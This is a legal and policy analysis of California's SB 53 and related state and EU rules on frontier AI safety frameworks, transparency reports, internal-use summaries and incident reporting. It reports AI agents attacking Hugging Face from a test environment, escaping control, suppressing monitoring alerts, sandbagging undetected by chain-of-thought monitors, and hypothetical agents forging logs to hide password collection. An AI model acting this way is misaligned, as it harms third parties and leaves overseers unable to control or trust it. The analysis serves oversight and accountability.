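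A threshold can be hard to apply even when it is stated in numbers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from the company's California framework, has a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is like a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, which is like an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

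This second test requires Anthropic to estimate how fast AI would have improved without help from AI, which nobody can observe. In July 2026 it added that a constant overall pace of progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A framework also has to deal with inconclusive tests. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections against weapons misuse for its next model before it had determined that the model needed them. The threshold for needing them was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use such weapons. OpenAI likewise writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. Under such a rule, uncertainty leads to more protection. However, OpenAI only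 describes what it has done and doesn't promise to do it again.

On outside assessment, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from experts. Anthropic's voluntary policy is more specific and requires at least one outside reviewer to examine a risk report (a periodic account of the dangers of its models) if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and sees nearly everything. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it largely controls when the duty begins.

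OpenAI gives its most concrete details about the security of model weights. It encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and its access controls include approval by more than one person and detailed logs. It also restricts outgoing connections from the isolated environments where its models run. Its discussion of incidents mostly refers to an internal response plan. It lists ways it might learn of an incident, such as automated monitoring, employees, users and the press, but sets no deadlines of its own for investigating one.

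Governance provisions should make clear who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports and any plans that depend on them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. OpenAI names the subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law, but refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework for more detail on release decisions.

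OpenAI's document is weakest on internal use. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI writes that its processes apply to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones, but does not say which cases.

### One threshold from test to decision

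METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer that must follow both European and Californian rules. A developer can adapt the draft's cyber threshold.

The capability is carrying out damaging cyberattacks without human help, for no more than human experts would cost. METR treats a model as having this capability when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take the median human expert eight hours. A collects 40 problems of that length. It gives the model the tools and instructions that a determined attacker would use, because weaker ones would make the model look safer than it is.

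A model at the 50% threshold would solve 20 of the 40 problems on average, but A should act on a lower score because such a model could fall below 20 by chance. If each problem is an independent trial, the model will solve 14 or fewer about 4% of the time, and 15 or fewer about 8% of the time. A wants at most a 5% chance of missing a model that has reached the threshold, so it sets the trigger at 15. Its new model solves 17, so A treats it as over the threshold even though its measured success rate is only 42.5%.

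A's framework, following METR's example, then requires several protections before release. Customers must prove their identity to use the advanced cyber abilities, and A sends cyber requests from anyone else to a weaker model. A uses software and staff to monitor for criminal use, and bans the users responsible. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters its inputs and outputs.

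METR's developer has to secure its systems against most malicious attackers before it starts to build the model, much earlier than it needs its other protections, because identity checks are useless once somebody has stolen the weights. This corresponds to the third of five security levels devised by RAND, a research institute. Since this security has to be in place before training, the developer has to forecast the model's abilities rather than wait for the test.

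A's chief risk officer decides whether the protections are good enough and signs a written decision. The board can stop a release the officer has approved, but it can't order one the officer has refused. SB 53 requires neither this arrangement nor the identity checks, but A breaches its own framework if the sales team opens the model to unverified customers a week early. If A had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General would first have to prove that identity checks were needed.

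A framework also needs a higher threshold for later models. In November 2025, METR added a second cyber tier, based on problems that take an expert 40 hours. This tier calls for security strong enough to resist sophisticated state-level attackers. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient for either tier.

### Redacting and changing the text

A may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A has good reason to withhold the 40 test problems, since a later model might be trained on them and attackers could learn from them. Withholding the trigger of 15 would be harder to justify, because without it nobody outside A could tell whether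 A had followed its rule.

Under the New York State Assembly's text of the state's original bill, the Attorney General could request a copy of a developer's safety framework with only the redactions required by federal law. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no such right, so the office would have to obtain the full text through an investigation.

A must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". Whenever it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", but raising the trigger from 15 to 20 surely qualifies, since it would exempt A's present model from all the protections.

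Nobody has to approve the change, and the law doesn't require the justification to be good. A could write, for example, that its competitors had released similar models without identity checks. But A may not lie about its reasons, because the law separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

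Another weakness is that a developer can publish a change to its framework up to 30 days after making it. Suppose A drops the identity checks on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. A has met the deadline, but customers and officials have spent four weeks relying on a text it no longer follows. The statute doesn't say whether the old text still binds A during those weeks. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days, which is the legal minimum. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its voluntary policy by the day it takes effect, and California could remove the delay by requiring the same of every developer the statute covers.

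### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy many times, and in February 2026 it loosened the policy's central promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. That promise did not depend on what other companies did.

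Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced that promise. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would gain little from it. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

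Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic tries to address this with two conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model over the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.

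Both promises depend on facts about rival companies that Anthropic admits it often won't know. They also apply only above a threshold that Anthropic has found hard to define. In practice, a regulator could almost never show that Anthropic had broken them.

Under the revision, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "ambitious but achievable" but makes clear that they are not hard commitments. Readers therefore now learn more about the company's risks but have less assurance that it will stop if those risks become too high.

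SB 53 had been in force for almost two months by then, but its rule on material changes seems not to have applied. Before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its California document and announced that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. Anthropic changed its own policy openly, publishing its reasons and keeping the older versions online. The law would have required little more even if the policy had been Anthropic's California framework.

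### Whether the law rewards vague promises

The penalty for breaking a safety framework gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove numbers and deadlines from it. An early version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, and by October 2024 the company had to disclose that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic (2026)). It then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed tests. If the three-month deadline had been in a California framework, the delay could have been a violation, while a competitor that had promised to test "regularly" would have had nothing to disclose.

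Both OpenAI and Anthropic now have a legally required document and a separate voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) says it designed its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach. One innocent explanation is that the voluntary policies use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's does not depend on a compute threshold. But having two documents also lets a company put its most demanding promises in the one that the state may be unable to enforce.

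In the first public dispute, in February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify language in its Preparedness Framework that it considered ambiguous. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework, but OpenAI could respond by pointing to the framework's ambiguity.

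Defenders of the law reply that publishing a framework restrains companies even where the wording is loose. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that developers would become publicly accountable for their commitments or pay penalties. A framework that omits any of the ten matters does not comply, even if the company follows the rest carefully. Researchers, customers and journalists can also compare frameworks and ask why one company publishes a threshold and another does not.

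Independent researchers have begun to grade companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or named a capability at which it would pause development.

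The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours strict regulation, asked a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades cover each company's whole safety record, including its framework.

Both exercises predate SB 53's entry into force and the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can't show whether the law has made frameworks better or vaguer. SaferAI's scores measure what a company has written, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework. Still, the low scores show that publication alone had not produced demanding frameworks by 2025. The objection is mostly right about penalties, because it is easier to penalise a company for breaking an exact promise than a loose one. It is weaker about publicity, because a vague framework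 is easy to recognise next to a specific one.

### Stricter designs in Europe and New York

A legislature can reduce developers' incentive to write vague frameworks by prescribing more of the process. The EU does this through the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, while others must show compliance another way. The code's first safety commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, so signatories cannot just describe their existing practices.

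METR's example, which draws mainly on the code, shows how much more a European framework contains. Its developer:

- always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people;
- defines tiers of capability for each risk, with at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when they will reach it;
- runs light tests during training, for instance each time effective compute doubles, and a full assessment before release;
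- repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions;
- gives independent evaluators the strongest versions of its models, including ones with few safeguards, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one.

A's cyber threshold would fit easily into this scheme, but A would also have to say when it expected to reach the 40-hour tier. A vague sentence about watching for dangerous capabilities would not be enough. But the code leaves the most important choices to the company. METR points out that the code prescribes neither the tiers nor the safeguards in its example, so a provider could follow every step and still set its thresholds too high.

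The public may also see less under the European rules, which allow a provider to publish a summary of its framework. OpenAI publishes one document that serves as its framework in California and as the summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework in Europe. That separate framework may contain details missing from the document Californians can read.

Under the New York State Assembly's text of the state's original bill, large developers had to write a safety protocol and could not deploy models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to describe their tests in detail, keep records full enough for outsiders to repeat those tests, name senior staff responsible for compliance and put appropriate safeguards in place. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by certain crimes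 that a model carried out without meaningful human involvement.

Vague drafting would have helped developers much less under that bill, because a developer with an empty protocol would still have faced the ban, and following a detailed one would not have been a complete defence. The ban also covered more than California's duties on release, because the bill defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model, even one it never released, except for purposes such as developing or testing it.

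The bill would have been hard to apply because it did not define "unreasonable". A's model solved 17 of 40 problems, and A added identity checks, monitoring and filters. Whether the remaining risk was reasonable would depend on how well those protections worked, how much the model helped defenders and what attackers could already do with other tools. A would have had to judge this before release. After an attack, a court might have disagreed and imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts make similar judgments about reasonable care in negligence cases, but they have little experience with the risks of frontier models. Under the text that replaced the bill, a court would mainly have to decide whether A had done what it promised.

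## Reporting on each model before release and during internal use

A transparency report covers one model, while a safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Outsiders can use the report to compare what the company did before releasing the model with what it promised in its framework. The largest developers usually publish this information in a system card, a long document on a model's tests and safeguards. Under SB 53, a system card counts as the report if it contains the required items.

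### When a report is due

A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A pilot with a single hospital counts, even if the public can't use the model. Lending the model to a security firm for testing doesn't count, because the California Legislature excluded access given mainly for development or evaluation. Use by the developer's own staff isn't deployment either.

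Nobody has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period. A can publish it and open the model to customers at the same time, leaving outside experts no time to object before release.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". A must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model qualifies, while B has no framework and must judge each case itself. Suppose A promises a new report whenever a model's score on a danger test rises by at least a tenth. Its released model solved 17 of 40 hacking problems, so an update that solves 19 needs a report and one that solves 18 does not. But if A compares each update only with the one before, it could go from 17 to 18 and then to 19 without a new report. A well-drafted framework would compare every update with the last model that had a report.

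### What A and B would publish

Both companies must report the first four items below. Company A must also report the last four because it is a large frontier developer. These summarise its risk assessments and how it followed its framework.

| Required item | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Website, and a way for people to contact the company | Web address and contact form | Web address and contact form |
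| Release date, languages and kinds of output | 1 June; 40 languages; text and images | 1 June; English; text |
| Intended uses | Office work, research and programming | Programming |
| General restrictions on use | No weapons work; advanced cyber functions only for customers who prove their identity | No illegal use |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Tests for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Not required |
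| Results | 17 of 40 hacking problems solved, above the trigger of 15 | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | One firm, for four weeks, with the model's refusals switched off | Not required |
| Other steps under the framework | Identity checks, monitoring, and a written decision by the chief risk officer | Not required |

B's report fits on a page and doesn't have to mention any danger from the model, although B used about 40% more compute than A. If B ran its own tests and found that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, SB 53 would not require B to publish the finding. The exemption saves B very little, because summarising tests it has already run would take almost no work.

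A's entries are more detailed than the law clearly requires. The statute calls for "summaries" but does not specify how long or exact they must be. A could write that it had tested for cyber risk, found the model above its threshold and applied safeguards, without saying how far above the threshold the model was. The Legislature encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require it. A also has to summarise only the assessments that its framework requires.

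One document can cover several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

### The system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes that level much as it describes the top cyber tier in its California framework.

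| Statutory item | What OpenAI reports | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 September 2026 | The date itself |
| Restrictions | Stricter limits for users it knows or predicts to be under 18 | The model's answers, but not how OpenAI predicts age |
| Risk assessments | Tests of cyber ability, of alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions and authority) and of its ability to evade monitoring | The description of the tests |
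| Results | Critical cyber ability; about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Very little, because the tasks are internal |
| Outside evaluators | Among others, Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, worked with OpenAI on tests of hidden instructions | Gray Swan's own account, if it gives one |
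| Other steps | Encrypted copies of the weights, monitoring of all internal work in which Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that the model must pass before internal use | Almost nothing from outside |

Even an exact result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI tested how well Astra resists instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. Astra's success rate was 99.79%, up from 96.23%, so its failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if attempts are independent and equally strong, an attacker who tries 330 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, because 0.9979^330 is about 0.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the 0.21% without the company's collection of attacks, and publishing them would help attackers.

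SB 53 requires A or OpenAI to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require the evaluators to be independent, or the developer to publish the evaluators' conclusions in their own words. A company could truthfully report that an outside firm tested the model for four weeks and leave out that the firm advised against release, unless the omission made the report misleading.

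Reports are also hard to compare. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, tests and grading methods change. A higher score in a newer card therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is safer. Researchers can still compare what different companies choose to disclose.

OpenAI also published results that count against its own methods. To catch misbehaviour, it monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. A developer that can't detect this can't be sure that a low danger score is accurate. The Critical rating is less open to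 doubt, since a model can't get a high score by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI has changed the card several times since release and lists the changes at the top. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected scores from a misconfigured health test and added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that run on Astra. SB 53 does not require a list of changes, but without one a reader might not know what a company had claimed on release day.

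### Why internal use has its own duty

A transparency report published at release comes too late to prevent harm the model does before then, and a developer doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. Yet a model may have more opportunity to do damage inside the company than outside it. A developer's AI agents can have access to source code, unreleased weights and thousands of processors, and the developer may not yet have added the safeguards that the released version will have.

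In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had been testing two models, one of which it had not released. No transparency report was due for the unreleased model.

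The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models. He also alleges that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

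### The summaries sent to the state

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default. A developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the law gives the office no express power to reject that schedule.

For example, A might report that 300 employees use the new model as a coding agent, that the agents can't reach the unreleased weights, and that the agents got around a monitoring system in 3 of 200 attempts during tests. It could also explain how it fixed the flaw. The statute doesn't require this detail because it doesn't say what a summary must contain.

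The provision covers "any" assessments, so it requires A to summarise the assessments it makes but doesn't require A to make them. An obligation to make them can come only from A's framework, which must describe how A assesses internal risk. OpenAI's framework covers internal models only "in some cases", so OpenAI might make no assessment in other cases and have nothing to summarise.

The duty also has gaps before a model is finished. It applies only to frontier models, so A could let its agents run for months on the version from before reinforcement learning, which is just under the compute threshold, without having to send the state a summary of the risks. The law doesn't define "internal use" either, so a developer might argue that it covers employees' work with a model but not the tests and training runs done while building it. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, so under this interpretation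 the summaries would leave out the kind of activity that led to the best-known incident so far.

Three months is also too long an interval for the summaries to serve as timely warnings. If A sends them at the end of each quarter and completes an assessment on 2 April, the office receives the summary on 30 June, 89 days later. By then A may have released the model. The summaries are more useful for tracking how internal risks develop over a year, provided someone at the office has the expertise to understand them.

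The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Legislature kept them confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. Confidentiality also lets A describe the flaw in its monitoring without revealing it to attackers or competitors, but it means nobody outside the office can compare A's private account with its public one.

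The public may not learn even in general terms what the internal-use summaries contain. From January 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly information about critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to include the summaries. The office must review incident reports, but it has no similar duty to review the summaries. The law expressly allows it to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. These differences may be drafting oversights. A short amendment could require the office to read the summaries, share them with the Attorney General and publish trends without company names.

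The California Attorney General has had to use subpoenas to seek information about OpenAI's internal testing. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced one at the end of September. His November complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

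From January 2027, large frontier developers must send similar summaries to New York's new office. That office will have staff dedicated to frontier developers and, unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, can require developers to publish more information. New York could therefore develop more expertise than California in reading the summaries, though a developer may well send both states the same text.

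### False and misleading statements

Outsiders can check little of these reports and must largely rely on the developer's honesty. SB 53 bans every frontier developer, including B, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements outside official reports, such as those in a blog post or an interview with the chief executive. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework.

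B does not have to disclose its nerve agent tests. But if it writes that it "tested the model thoroughly for weapons risk" and omits the result, the statement is true but misleading. The state would need another law to fine B for this, because SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The good-faith exemption also requires the developer to have acted reasonably in making the statement. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12 hacking problems when it solved 17, because a faulty scoring program missed five correct answers. The exemption applies if the developer had checked the program with normal care. But if an engineer had warned that the scores looked wrong and the developer published them without checking, it would not be exempt even if it sincerely believed them, because relying on them was unreasonable.

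Developers sometimes make honest mistakes in these documents. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when a later section said "very low". The error made the models look slightly more dangerous than Anthropic believed they were. Without an exemption for good faith, companies would have reason to avoid corrections, since they would be admitting a violation each time. But the exemption makes the ban harder to enforce, because most of the evidence about what a developer knew is inside the company.

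A statement can also become untrue after publication. In its September card, OpenAI described universal monitoring as a safeguard for internal use of Astra. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This doesn't show that the September statement was false or dishonest, since OpenAI may have discovered the problem later or in a different system. SB 53 doesn't expressly require companies to correct a published report. But a company that repeated a claim after learning it was wrong would have difficulty invoking good faith.

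### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The allegation concerned safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk.

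In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was over the threshold, but could not rule this out. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards against a rogue model in place before release.

OpenAI answered that the framework requires these extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

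The Midas Project argued those tests could not settle the matter because a less advanced OpenAI model already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI treated the model as having high cyber ability when it couldn't rule this out, but treated it as lacking autonomy when its measurements were inconclusive. This way of handling uncertainty is hard to defend as cautious. It may still have been lawful, because the framework could require different levels of proof for the two abilities.

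A court would first have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February, since the company's current California document dates from May. If it was, the court would have to interpret the disputed passage. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading could protect what it said about its compliance but would not excuse a failure to apply safeguards that the framework required. And if the clarification in the system card materially changed the framework, the 30-day rule on publishing changes applied.

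The allegation remains unresolved. The Attorney General's November lawsuit challenges different statements, including OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

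## Recognising and reporting a critical safety incident

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, B as well as A, to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. The California Legislature limited the term to four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
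2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count.

The New York and Illinois laws define "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

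The first three kinds of incident all require harm, though not the same amount. A broken wrist is enough for the first and third, because the law doesn't require the injury to be serious. The second presumably requires harm on the scale set out in the definition of catastrophic risk, because such a risk hasn't materialised until a loss that large occurs.

Under this definition, A must file a report if a warehouse robot running on its model escapes its operators' control and breaks a worker's wrist, but if a foreign intelligence service copies all of A's weights, A need not report anything until somebody is hurt. By then, A may have no way of knowing that an attack abroad involved its model. The act's chapter on employees' reports uses a wider definition, which also counts unauthorised access to weights that leads to property damage or loss, so the narrower wording for companies may be a drafting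 slip.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires both deception of the developer and materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer therefore does not have to report an agent that openly ignores its instructions and attacks another company, because the agent hasn't deceived it. Nor does it have to report an agent that deletes a line from a log to hide a failed software test, because that deception does little to show that catastrophic risk has increased.

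### From event to report

A developer can turn the definition into a series of questions:

1. Did the event involve one of its own frontier models? If not, it has no duty to report, although the law encourages frontier developers to report similar incidents involving their smaller models.
2. Did anyone die or suffer bodily injury? If so, the developer must report the event if it resulted from unauthorised access to the weights or from a loss of control.
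3. Did a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage? If so, the developer must report it if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.
4. Did the model deceive the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk? If all of this is true, the developer must report the event even if it did no harm.
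5. Does a reportable incident pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury? If so, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

| Event | Must the developer report it in California? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy A's unreleased weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Stolen weights count only if death or bodily injury results |
| An intruder alters the weights of A's model, and a hospital using it gives a patient a harmful dose | Yes | Unauthorised modification led to bodily injury |
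| B's model gives a user bad medical advice, and the user dies | Probably not | Nobody tampered with the weights or lost control of the model |
| During ordinary work, A's agent forges its logs to hide that it is collecting passwords to A's servers | Probably | It deceived A outside a test, but A must still judge what this shows about catastrophic risk |
| A tells an agent to try to evade monitoring, and it succeeds | No | The evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour |
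| A model that C has fine-tuned escapes C's control and injures someone | C has no duty | C isn't a frontier developer, though it can file a report as a member of the public |

The forged logs are the hardest case because the law doesn't define a baseline for "materially increased". A sensible baseline would be A's last risk assessment. If A had concluded that its agents could not hide their activity from its monitors, and one then did, the risk is higher than A believed. A company that had never assessed the risk could more easily claim that nothing had changed.

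### Deadlines and what starts them

California allows developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In Illinois, the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* gives the 24-hour deadline for Illinois.

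A provider that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must send a first report to the AI Office within the period listed in the table for that kind of harm, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. It must report harm that it reasonably suspects its model caused, as well as harm with an established link to the model.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
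| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk to life or of serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
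| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer whose model weights are stolen must report the theft under the Code within five days, even if nobody is hurt, but may never have to report it under California law.

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't specify whether a company discovers it on learning the facts or on concluding that those facts meet the definition. New York's text leaves less room for delay, because its 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose an engineer at A finds the forged logs on 1 March, and A's lawyers decide on 12 March that the event qualifies. In California, A could argue that it has until 27 March. In New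 York, its report would probably have been due on 4 March.

Neither deadline starts before the developer is aware of the event, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. A letter from several state attorneys general to OpenAI, published in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face for a week. SB 53 requires A to describe in its framework how it identifies incidents, but it sets no standard for identifying them, and B doesn't need a framework.

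A developer can also discover an incident long before disclosing it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI discovered the access to one site, a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, in August and gave notification on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline whatever the day of discovery, and a 15-day deadline if it knew before 26 August. The access probably wasn't a critical safety incident under the state definition, since it caused no known injury, so the example only shows how much the length of a deadline could matter.

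The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred. If A learns that thieves have its weights and plan to use them against a hospital the next day, the theft isn't yet a critical safety incident, and SB 53 doesn't require A to warn anyone. A responsible company would call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

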